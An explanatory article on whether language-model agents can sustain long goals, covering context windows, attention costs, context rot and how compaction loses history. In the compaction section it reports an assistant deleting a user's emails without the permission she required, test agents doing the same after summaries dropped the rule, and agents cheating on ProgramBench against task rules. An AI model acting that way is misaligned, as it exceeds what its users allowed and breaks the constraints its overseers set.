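# Can AI agents sustain long-range goals? Context limits, external memory and self-initiated activity

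## What is a language-model agent, and what would sustaining a goal require of it?

A language-model agent is a large language model run in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The actions are mostly small, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web, and an agent completes a large job by taking hundreds of them. Developers now build agents that work on one assignment for hours, and others that run intermittently for months. Whether such a system can pursue a single goal for that long depends partly on the model and partly on the software, records and timers around it, and their contributions are easy to confuse.

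A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it behaves, and they normally stay the same while people use it. In one call, software turns a text into tokens, and the model repeatedly computes the next token and adds it to the text until the answer is complete. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the model was trained on. Everything in the call counts toward this limit, including standing instructions, messages, the results of earlier actions, descriptions of the available tools, and the answer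 as the model writes it.

The model only produces text. If it outputs a request to run the tests, another program, called the harness, has to read the request and run them. The harness also stores the history, manages memory and controls when the model is called. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" for the model with its prompting and "harness" for everything around it, while in wider use an agent is the model working inside its loop. *Building always-on agents* (Anthropic, 2026) uses "run" for one stretch of work, from the event that starts it to the moment the loop stops, and "session" for the stored transcript of messages and tool calls within which a run takes place.

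### One loop on a small coding task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows OpenAI's coding agent Codex through a small request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

For the first call, the harness assembles a prompt. It contains descriptions of the tools (one runs commands, another updates a plan, a third searches the web), general instructions for the model, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's one sentence. The call ends after the model outputs some reasoning and a request to print the README file.

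The harness runs the command on the user's machine and calls the model again. The new prompt repeats the first one word for word, then adds the reasoning, the command and the text of the README. The calls continue in this way, each with a longer prompt, until the model's output contains no tool request, only a message that the diagram is in place. The harness then ends the loop and returns control to the user. In Bolin's example, the user complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the harness sends everything again with the complaint at the end.

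A model retains nothing from one call to the next, and the calls don't change its weights. What it worked out in the first call is available in the second only to the extent that the prompt includes it, which is why Codex sends the reasoning back along with the results. The numbers the model computed while producing its answer either disappear or stay in a server's cache for a while. The cache saves time and money but adds no information, since the same text would produce the same numbers again. Bolin describes the requests as stateless, meaning that the server needs no record of earlier ones. If the transcript on the user's side is deleted, the next call has no information about earlier steps, such as opening the README.

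The edited README is still on the disk, however, and a later run could open it and find the diagram. Even in this small example, the system retains something that the model does not.

### Long context, long horizon and long-term memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish three things people often mean when they say an agent "handles long tasks". Long context is a property of the model and the infrastructure that serves it, measured by how many tokens one call can cover. A long horizon is a property of the task, measured by how many sequential decisions or actions it requires, whoever attempts it. Long-term memory is a property of the system, which has it if information available at one step or session is still available, in some form, at a much later one.

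Long context, a long task horizon and long-term memory can each occur without the others. A model has only long context if it reads a thousand pages of contracts in a very large window, answers one question about them in a single step, and keeps no memory of them for the next session. A model playing chess has only a long horizon if its harness shows it just the current position before each move. The game may last a hundred moves, but each prompt is short, and the model needs no record of earlier moves because the current position contains what matters. An assistant has only long-term memory if it stores a user's food preferences and loads them into each short, unrelated request for a recipe.

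A larger context window does not by itself let an agent resume its work in a new session days later. Nor does a database of notes make a model better at choosing the next step in a sequence of four hundred dependent ones. The chess example works only because the current position shows what is needed to choose the next move. In most long projects, the current state of the world does not show why somebody rejected an approach last week, so the system has to store that reason.

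Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the harness is often what limits how long a task an agent can complete, since the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. Their survey covers 1,547 papers, which a single annotator sorted largely by rule, so the claim is an informed reading of the literature, not a measurement. They also list as an open problem how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the harness.

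### How fast a window fills

Because each prompt contains the previous one, its length follows a simple formula, which Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, writes out for coding agents:

C_t = C_0 + Σ (o_j + r_j), summed over every step j before step t.

Here C_t is the number of tokens the model receives at step t, C_0 is the size of the first prompt, o_j is the model's output at step j, and r_j is the tool's result at that step. A step is one call to the model plus the result of the action it requested.

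If each step adds 2,000 tokens of tool output and 300 tokens of the model's own text, the history grows by 2,300 tokens a step. Not counting the first prompt, a 200,000-token window fills after about 87 steps, and a 1,000,000-token window after about 435.

Total input grows much faster than the history does, because every call includes the whole history again. Filling the smaller window takes about 8.6 million input tokens over the 87 calls. Filling the larger window, which is five times the size, takes about 217 million, or twenty-five times as many. Caching makes this affordable. In Kumar's reconstruction of 600 published agent transcripts, under close to ideal caching, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache. Caching doesn't make extra room in the window, though, because Anthropic counts cached tokens towards it like any others.

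An estimate of 2,300 tokens a step is on the high side, at least for coding. Kumar's transcripts cover two harnesses and two models, and the median tool result in each of the four combinations was 118 to 286 tokens. Nine in ten results were below about 1,260. The mean matters more than the median for how fast a window fills, because a few huge outputs take up a lot of room. The breakdown by type of action implies a mean of roughly 450 tokens, and adding 300 for the model's own text gives about 750 a step. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. One model averaged 62 steps a task, and the mean context across the models tested was 69,000 to 80,000 tokens, which implies roughly 1,200 tokens a step.

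| Growth per step | Basis | Steps to fill 200,000 tokens | Steps to fill 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 tokens | The assumption above | 87 | 435 |
| About 1,200 tokens | *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | About 170 | About 830 |
| About 750 tokens | Kumar's mean tool result, plus 300 | About 270 | About 1,330 |

All three rows describe programming, and an agent that reads long documents or web pages may well fill its window sooner. What fills the context also differs from agent to agent, but tool results usually take up the largest share. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports this pattern in real use of several recent systems, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

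Part of the context window is in use before the agent starts work. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, repairs a login bug. Instructions, project conventions and notes from earlier sessions occupy about 7,900 tokens before the user types anything, and the user's request adds 45. The agent then reads four files (6,900 tokens in total), searches the code, makes two edits and runs the tests. By the closing summary, the total is about 19,700 tokens. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they suggest that one small repair uses about a tenth of a 200,000-token window.

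Leading models in late 2026 usually had a context window of a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four of its latest models, from Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 tokens for several older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with input limited to 922,000, so an agent's history would fill the input limit after about 400 steps at 2,300 tokens a step. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon takes up to a million tokens of input and output combined, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

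A million-token window holds some 600,000 to 800,000 English words. At 2,300 tokens a step, it fills after about 435 steps, or a little over seven hours at an assumed pace of one step a minute. Even at the lightest usage in the table, it fills in less than a day. A month of unbroken work at 2,300 tokens a step would produce about 99 million tokens, or about a hundred full windows. Anthropic's interface rejects a request with an error when the input alone is longer than the window, so the harness has to cut the history, summarise it or start afresh from notes long before the month is over.

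### Three limits and a four-part test

The bounded context window is the first of three limits on an agent meant to keep a goal for days or months. It causes problems even before it is full, because a model's accuracy tends to fall as its input grows, an effect known as context rot.

The second limit is that lasting memory is stored outside the model. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary agent as one that resets after each task and discards the observations it gathered, the tool results it relied on and the sub-goals it gave up. To keep any of this, the system must write it to a file or database, then later find the right record and load it back into the context window, and each of these steps can fail.

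Third, the model computes nothing until something calls it, even in products that look permanently active. Anthropic says an always-on agent is actually idle most of the time, until an incoming event or a timer starts a run. Ding and colleagues instead define an always-on agent by the state it keeps between tasks, whether or not it runs every second. The two descriptions are compatible, but stored state does not start a run, however complete its record of an unfinished job.

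All three limits apply to the model as developers now deploy it. The harness can partly work around each one, so whether agents can sustain a goal is a question about the whole system. Even if the system can sustain one, how much the model contributes is a separate question.

To see what would count as sustaining a long-range goal, suppose a company asks an agent to make sure customers can log in to its website for the next three months.

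The agent has to keep working toward the goal over many steps. Three hundred steps into an investigation of a slow database, its work should still be about logins. Chen and colleagues call this coherence, meaning that the agent's actions remain consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. Typical failures are losing track of an earlier decision or declaring a half-finished repair complete.

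To sustain a goal, an agent has to be able to resume work after a break. Runs end because a machine restarts, the context window fills up or there is nothing to do for the moment, and at the start of the next run the agent must establish what it has finished and what remains. If an employee has to explain the job again every morning, the agent is relying on the employee to sustain the goal.

The agent has to revise its plans while keeping the same goal, for example if the first repair fails or the outside service that checks passwords shuts down. If it abandons the logins and starts redesigning the home page, the goal itself has changed, which is a failure called goal drift. Revising plans also includes stopping, for instance when the company closes the website in the second month.

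The agent also has to act when the occasion arises. If a security certificate expires on the 14th, renewing it on the 16th leaves customers locked out for two days. The model cannot check the date until something calls it, so the harness needs a timer or some other trigger. Once called, the model must also connect today's date with a job it has seen only in a note.

Ordinary software already does parts of this without a language model. A nightly backup script restarts after every power cut and runs on time for years, but when the disk fills up, it fails the same way every night until a person checks on it.

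## How much of a long context window can a model use?

A month of steady work would fill a million-token window about a hundred times. A larger window would hold more of that work, but longer inputs require more memory and computation, and models tend to use them less reliably than short ones.

### What attention costs

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it, and the layer updates this vector with information from other tokens. It does so by attention, which works in four steps:

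1. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value.
2. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to that point. The comparison multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, which gives a score.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight of token i is exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), where s_i is its score and the sum covers all the tokens compared.
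4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to update the token.

In "The ladder would not fit in the lift because it was too long", the vector for "it" can pick up information from "ladder" if the query for "it" matches the key for "ladder". Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and the next layer starts from the updated vectors.

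The model compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so a text of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in every head of every layer. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Once the model has read the prompt, each new token adds only its own comparisons with the tokens before it. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of those earlier tokens, the server stores them in a cache. The space for one token is:

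2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and normally uses 2 bytes per number. One token therefore takes 327,680 bytes of memory, or about 0.33 MB, and a million tokens would take about 330 GB. The model's weights take about 140 GB, and one Nvidia H100 processor has 80 GB of memory.

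| Tokens in the window | Comparisons per head and layer | Cache at 0.33 MB per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 million | 3.3 GB |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 33 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 330 GB |
| 10,000,000 | 50 trillion | 3,300 GB |

The arithmetic puts no hard limit on the length of the window. Developers choose a length based on the hardware they can afford and the lengths they trained the model to handle. Meta chose 128,000 tokens for this model.

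### Sparse attention and smaller caches

Llama 3.1 70B already keeps its cache smaller by sharing 8 sets of keys and values among its 64 query heads. With a separate set for each head, the cache for a million tokens would take up about 2,600 GB. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the shared cache but lose some precision.

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. In one common form, a layer compares each token only with the last few hundred. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes several models that mix such layers with full-attention layers. One of them, Step 3.7 Flash, has three layers with a 512-token window for every full-attention layer. In the 80-layer example, that pattern would shrink the cache for a million tokens from 330 GB to about 82 GB. But the cache would still grow in proportion to the text's length,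 and the comparisons in the 20 full-attention layers would grow with its square. And information from far back could reach a token only through those 20 layers.

Other designs replace attention in some layers with a running state of fixed size. The computation per token in such a layer stays constant as the text grows, but the same number of values has to represent more and more text. Belcak and colleagues note that developers have repeatedly proposed models that keep computation per token constant in every layer, but have never widely adopted them.

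Longer contexts still cost more to run. On rented H100s, Belcak and colleagues found that generating a token with a window of 256,000 tokens cost 3.6 times as much as with 16,000 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Qwen 3 Coder Next is a hybrid with a fixed-size state in three layers out of four, so its ratio suggests that length still adds cost even when most layers are cheaper. The ratio doesn't show that the model is expensive, because it compares each model only with itself.

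### From position effects to context rot

A model can accept a million tokens and still use them poorly. Early evidence came from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), which gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or end and dropped when it was in the middle.

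In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested whether length alone harms a model's performance. Longer tests are often harder for other reasons, since a bigger graph takes more searching and a longer story has more characters to follow. The researchers therefore kept the question fixed and varied the amount of surrounding text, using 18 models, eight input lengths and 11 positions for the relevant sentence. In this kind of test, called needle-in-a-haystack, a model has to find one planted fact (the needle) in a long text. The needle usually shares words with the question, which makes it easy to find. Hong and colleagues wrote eight needles per topic, some close to the question in meaning and wording and others further away.

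Accuracy fell as the input got longer for every kind of needle, and it fell faster for needles that resembled the question less. The better models found even these in short inputs, so the difficulty of the question doesn't explain the fall. The needle's position made no notable difference. Position did matter in another of their experiments, in which a model had to copy out one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in the series. Models put the different word in the right place most often when it came early. Position effects seem to depend on the task rather than to have disappeared with newer models.

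The experiment closest to an agent's situation used 306 questions about a user's past conversations. Each model answered once from a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from an extract of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did markedly better with the extract. Models that could reason at length before answering scored higher on both versions when they did, but a gap remained. Some errors came from excessive caution. For example, when asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

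The models in that study date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the results since then vary a good deal by task.

### What newer models still get wrong

Leading models can find one fact planted in a long text nearly every time. *SCOUT* (2026) describes them as near-perfect on this standard "needle" test and warns that such results create an illusion that long context is solved. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls RULER, a widely used set of needle-based tests, largely saturated for frontier models. It does not say the same of OOLONG, which asks for totals and comparisons over a whole document.

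Finding one item among several similar ones is harder. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. One task hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 on this task at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but 49.7 over the full range. The second average gives about half its weight to inputs above 512,000 tokens, so the model must have done badly on the longest ones. It still scored 98.3 over the full range on a task that involved learning to classify new items from labelled examples.

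GPT-5.2's score on the retrieval task falls similarly, from 88.2 to 47.3, but part of the drop may not be due to context rot. *LOCA-bench* (2026) lists the model's window as 400,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's window, so they may have removed the answer from GPT-5.2's longest inputs.

Models also get worse at combining facts at more ordinary context lengths. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the scores of 11 models fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Scores fell fastest on questions that required combining several facts, where Qwen3 Coder 480B dropped from 93% to 61%.

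The most relevant results for agents concern tracking changes, because an agent's history is largely a record of edits, commands and their effects. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 models on 12 datasets for tracking changes and learning patterns from many observations. In one dataset, a hundred tables each hold five cups and three balls. The text lists thousands of swaps, and the model has to say where the balls on one table ended up. Each swap is easy to follow, but missing a single relevant one can make the answer wrong. Other datasets cover piles of coins, a stock exchange's order book, parallel machine-learning experiments, and code as it changes over many commits.

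At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other commercial models scored near the maximum on recall. On the cups, coins and order book tasks, they often did no better than a simple guessing strategy, such as assuming that each pile of coins had not changed. Across the wider set of models, scores on the new datasets fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Models also learned less well from observations at long lengths, even though more observations should make learning easier.

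Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code, but an agent at work would be free to use it. A ten-line program could follow the cups perfectly. However, few projects record their state as a list of swaps, and a program can't easily work out from a transcript which of three half-finished repairs the agent has abandoned.

Some evidence suggests that longer inputs don't always lower scores. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning over real-world graphs, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores were low but steady, staying between 38% and 44% as the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant but would matter in practice if real. Because the comparison starts at 200,000 tokens, we can't tell from it how much either model's performance had already declined by then.

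Difficulty also depends on the questions asked, not just on the length of the context. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) held its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several simple versions, but their scores collapsed on harder ones. A statement that a model "works up to a million tokens" therefore means little unless the task is also specified.

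OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to most of the models in these tests. The newer models may well do better, but the gap in performance between finding a fact and tracking a changing state was large in tests published as late as October 2026.

### Why accuracy falls

One proposed cause is dilution of attention. Attention weights add up to one, so every extra token leaves less for the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points above all the others, which score the same. Its weight is then e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1), or 69% among 10,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To keep the same weight, its lead must grow by 2.3 points with each tenfold increase in length.

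The arithmetic is sound, but a real model has thousands of attention heads and can learn to produce larger leads, as its success with single needles suggests. There is little direct evidence of this kind of interference. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tests for it by comparing unrelated filler with various distractors at similar lengths, but only one of its paired comparisons, an 11-point drop for a Claude model, had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Dilution also does not explain why the 18 models tested by Hong and colleagues did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were shuffled, since shuffling did not change the text's length.

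The evidence that distractors lower accuracy is stronger, because researchers have added them deliberately and measured the effect. A distractor is a passage that resembles the answer but doesn't answer the question. Hong and colleagues asked models about the best writing advice from a college classmate and planted similar advice from a college professor in the input. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the input. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that the effect is not proportional to the share of distracting text. In *GraphNIAH*, by contrast, the type of distractor made little difference, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task. An agent's history seems especially prone to the problem because it accumulates earlier versions of the same file and error messages from tests that now pass.

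A third explanation is that models see too few long examples in training. Texts that require a reader to connect facts hundreds of thousands of tokens apart are rare, and training on them is expensive for the reasons given above. This explanation is plausible but mostly untested, as neither *LEAPS* nor *ATLAS* varies the number of long examples and measures the effect. They offer only indirect evidence about training, and it conflicts. Yen and colleagues compared versions within a model family and found that models trained further to reason at length often did worse than their base models. Huang and colleagues compared different products and found that reasoning models' performance generally fell less with length than that of other models. Neither comparison isolates the cause.

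### What a window ten times larger would change

A ten-million-token window would hold about 4,350 steps at 2,300 tokens a step, or three days' work at one step a minute. A month of work at that rate would fill the window ten times. With full attention and no other way of reducing memory use, the 80-layer model would need 3.3 terabytes of cache for a single agent, and reading a full window would take a hundred times as many comparisons as reading a million tokens.

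A longer usable context window would help with some work. The harness would have to summarise the history less often, and an agent could keep a large codebase and several days of its own results in context. The longer window would help most when the agent doesn't know what to look for, for example when a decision from the first day contradicts one from the third and the agent hasn't noticed.

Often, though, an agent can search long documents instead of loading them whole into its context. Belcak and colleagues stored documents as files and let models search them with ordinary command-line tools, within a context of 16,000 tokens. On LongBench v2, a set of 503 questions about texts of up to two million words, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.8 points higher this way than when it received the documents directly, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.4 points lower. The researchers conclude that such tasks don't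 require long contexts, but allow that others may benefit from them. Their tests of long sequences of actions are weaker evidence about work lasting days, because many of the tasks were short. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the median full history was only 32,000 tokens for one model and 18,000 for the other.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the context that a model accesses in one call, about 100,000 to a million tokens, from the ten million or more tokens that it can reach by searching a log.

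The larger window would help least with tracking a changing project or remembering to act at the right moment, an ability that declines faster than question answering as the context grows. An agent that relied only on its window for three days of edits and reversals would face the kind of task that leading models failed in *LEAPS*, but about twenty times as long.

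## What is lost when an agent's history is cut or summarised?

An agent that works for a month has to remove nearly all of its history from the context window at some point. Suppose the company in the login example told its agent on the first day never to restart the database during office hours. Since then, the agent has read the error code 4071 in a log and found that a longer timeout doesn't fix the fault. When the window fills up, the harness's method of making room determines which of these three pieces of information the agent keeps.

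### Seven ways to make room

| Method | What stays in the window | What goes | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The latest messages | The oldest messages | The harness, by age |
| Clearing old tool results | Messages and tool requests | The output of older tool calls | The harness, by age and size |
| Compaction | A summary | Whatever the summary omits | The model that writes the summary |
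| Folding | The main thread and a short result for each finished subtask | The steps of the subtask | The agent |
| Structured eviction | User messages, and findings that recent work relies on | Older steps, starting with completed actions | A fixed rule that uses the agent's labels |
| Sub-agents | The main agent's own history and the reports it receives | The sub-agents' steps, which never enter the main window | The main agent and the sub-agents |
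| Indexed summary | A summary with a list of references | The full text, which moves to an archive | The agent |

Truncation keeps the most recent messages, which, as *SemaClaw* (2026) points out, are not necessarily the most relevant. It would remove the office-hours rule first, because that is the oldest message, unless the harness exempts the opening instructions.

Clearing tool results would keep the rule but lose the error code, unless the agent had repeated it in its own text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaces older output with a short placeholder. The agent can still see which command it ran, so it can run it again. *Blast Radius* (2026) reports that SWE-agent, a coding harness, is stricter, reducing any result more than five turns old to one line.

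Most coding harnesses rely on compaction, usually when the context window is 90 to 95% full. The harness asks the model for a summary, deletes the history and continues from the summary. The model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need, and *KVMem* (2026) shows why this choice can't always be right. Because a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can have the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between them, the model can't answer it from the summary. For example, two histories that differ only in the error code could both become "the log shows a database error". Developers try to prevent such losses by telling the model what to include. A prompt reproduced in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) has a section for constraints and another for identifiers, such as file paths, ports and dates, which the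 model must copy exactly.

Folding removes the steps of a subtask from the agent's context as soon as the subtask is finished. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a 2025 system called Context-Folding, in which the agent opens a separate context for a subtask and closes it with a short message to the main thread. The main thread stays near 8,000 tokens while the agent processes more than 100,000. Forty steps spent on the timeout might become one sentence, which is enough only if it records that the longer timeout failed. The model also needs special training that penalises it for letting the main thread grow too long or straying from the subtask.

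In Semenov and Dorofeev's method, structured eviction, the agent labels each stretch of its history as exploration or action while it works, and states which explorations each action relied on. When the prompt exceeds a limit, a program removes the oldest finished action first, since its edits remain on disk. The program removes an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it, and never removes a user's message. No model summarises the history, although the agent does write a short description of each exploration. A wrong label can make the program discard something the agent needs.

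A main agent can hand a job to a sub-agent, which starts with an empty context window and later sends back a report. Information can be lost in both the handoff and the report. The sub-agent can't follow the office-hours rule if it never received it, and its report may omit the error code. Salle and colleagues leave to future work a comparison of sub-agents and compaction under the same harness.

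An indexed summary lets an agent recover the original text. *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Memex, a system in which the agent writes a summary with a list of labels and moves the full text to a database. The agent can later use a label to retrieve the exact text. In one worked example, about 5,400 tokens of reasoning and tool output become a summary of about 300 tokens with six labels. The error code would remain in the database, but the agent would have to realise that it needed the code and recognise the right label.

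### How losses add up

A long job requires many compactions, and each summary after the first is partly a summary of a summary. If each summary keeps a given detail with probability p, and a lost detail never returns, the detail survives n summaries with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9, the chance of surviving ten summaries is about 0.35.

| Chance of surviving one summary | After 10 | After 30 | After 100 |
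|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

At the pace assumed earlier, an agent with a million-token window would summarise its history about a hundred times in a month's work. For the agent to have a 90% chance of still retaining the office-hours rule at the end, each summary would need a 99.9% chance of keeping it.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the detail also exists elsewhere. An agent that forgets a function's name can look it up in the file. The calculation also assumes that every detail is equally likely to survive. If half the details always survive and the other half survive each summary with probability 0.8, the average for one summary is still 0.9, but after ten summaries 55% of the details remain instead of 35%.

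Salle and colleagues counted how many of a task's rules were missing from successive summaries of an agent's history. On ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The agent has three rules to follow: it must not copy the original, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the first message, so once a summary replaces the history, the agent has them only if the summary restates them. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

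After one summary, 69% of the rules remained, compared with 36% after ten and 12% after thirty. If every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first, less than 3% would have remained after ten, so rules that survived the first summary were evidently more likely to survive later ones. The averages also combine models with very different omission rates. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The two GPT models generally summarised their history more often than Claude, so they probably account for most of the later summaries, which may explain part of the rise in omissions.

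Lost details can also return by accident. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent had to report ten facts at the end of a long job. After 106 of 108 compactions, none of the ten was in its context window. The two exceptions were consecutive and came after a search happened to turn up the facts again. Both summaries included all ten, but the next one had none.

### Rules disappear more often than goals

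The best-documented loss is of instructions about how to do the work. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based a test on an incident reported in February 2026. The open-source assistant OpenClaw had deleted a user's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the test, they asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletion.

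In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards. The summary had dropped the condition requiring permission in 75 sessions, and the agent violated it in 28 of those (37%). It also did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary had kept the condition.

The same researchers then inserted rules into transcripts of about 100,000 tokens and found that, on average, 17% survived one compaction. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost none of the rules given at the start. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer transcripts, kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. These rates are probably lower than users of leading products would see, because most of the summarising models were small and the researchers built many of the transcripts by joining separate conversations on similar topics. In coding-agent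 transcripts where the rules had been part of the original task, no method kept more than 28.6%.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real sessions with Claude Code, where 81% of the 269 constraints that users had stated were still in the next summary. The summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the rules. When they wrote their own summary prompt for ProgramBench, they explicitly asked for constraints, but the models still dropped them.

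A missing rule doesn't explain every violation. In the ProgramBench runs where agents cheated, they started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues note that the violation may even cause the omission, since an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

### Forgotten findings and repeated work

Compaction can also lose exact values. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that compaction destroyed 60% of facts and 54% of project constraints in its tests, although the paper argues for a rival storage method.

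Evidence on whether summaries omit failed attempts is less direct, because researchers have mostly measured repeated work. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) restored the same state at 590 compaction points and let an agent continue for up to five actions with either the raw recent history or the new summary. With the summary, the agent got stuck more often and then used actions to recover what it had already established.

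*CliffCompaction* (2026) counts how often an agent reopens files on SWE-bench Verified. With its full history, the agent took 36.7 steps per task and reread files 10.9 times. Summaries added 2.35 rereads per task, a sliding window added 3.8, and clearing old tool results combined with summaries added 4.68. An agent that sees an obvious gap in its history has reason to look again, but a smooth summary can omit a detail without any sign that it existed.

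Some agents recover from compaction less well than others. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one set of data-analysis tasks by 6.4 points. Among weaker agents that tended to stop early, compaction raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%. Runs with compaction also made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls to the model as runs without it.

### Why scores often hold up

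Despite these losses, agents often finish their tasks just as well. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found no clear effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. No alternative they tried clearly beat an ordinary summary, including saving the whole transcript to a file and telling the agent where it was. Having a smaller model write the summaries reduced GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Claude's. The tests were small, with three papers and two runs per configuration.

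The researchers attribute the steady scores partly to the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work remains on disk. A long history may also contain little that still matters. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes a search that had run for 145 rounds and about 700,000 characters without producing a candidate answer. Agents continuing the search mostly succeeded from eleven of twelve compacted versions of its history. The successful ones took a median of 14 further actions, compared with 49 in the original run.

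Semenov and Dorofeev's result for structured eviction has a similar explanation. GPT-5.4 worked through the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line and programming problems, in one session with a limit of 80,000 tokens. It solved 68.25% on average over five runs, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. The session processed more than 80 million tokens. If that total counts the whole prompt again at every call, as is usual for billing, it is equivalent to about 1,000 calls of 80,000 tokens each, or roughly eleven per task.

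The tasks are challenging, since the agent failed nearly a third of them, but each is independent. In the comparison, an agent that started every task in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier tasks, did just as well. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can keep working in one session without old material hurting its performance. It doesn't test whether the agent can remember something from task 3 that it needs in task 80.

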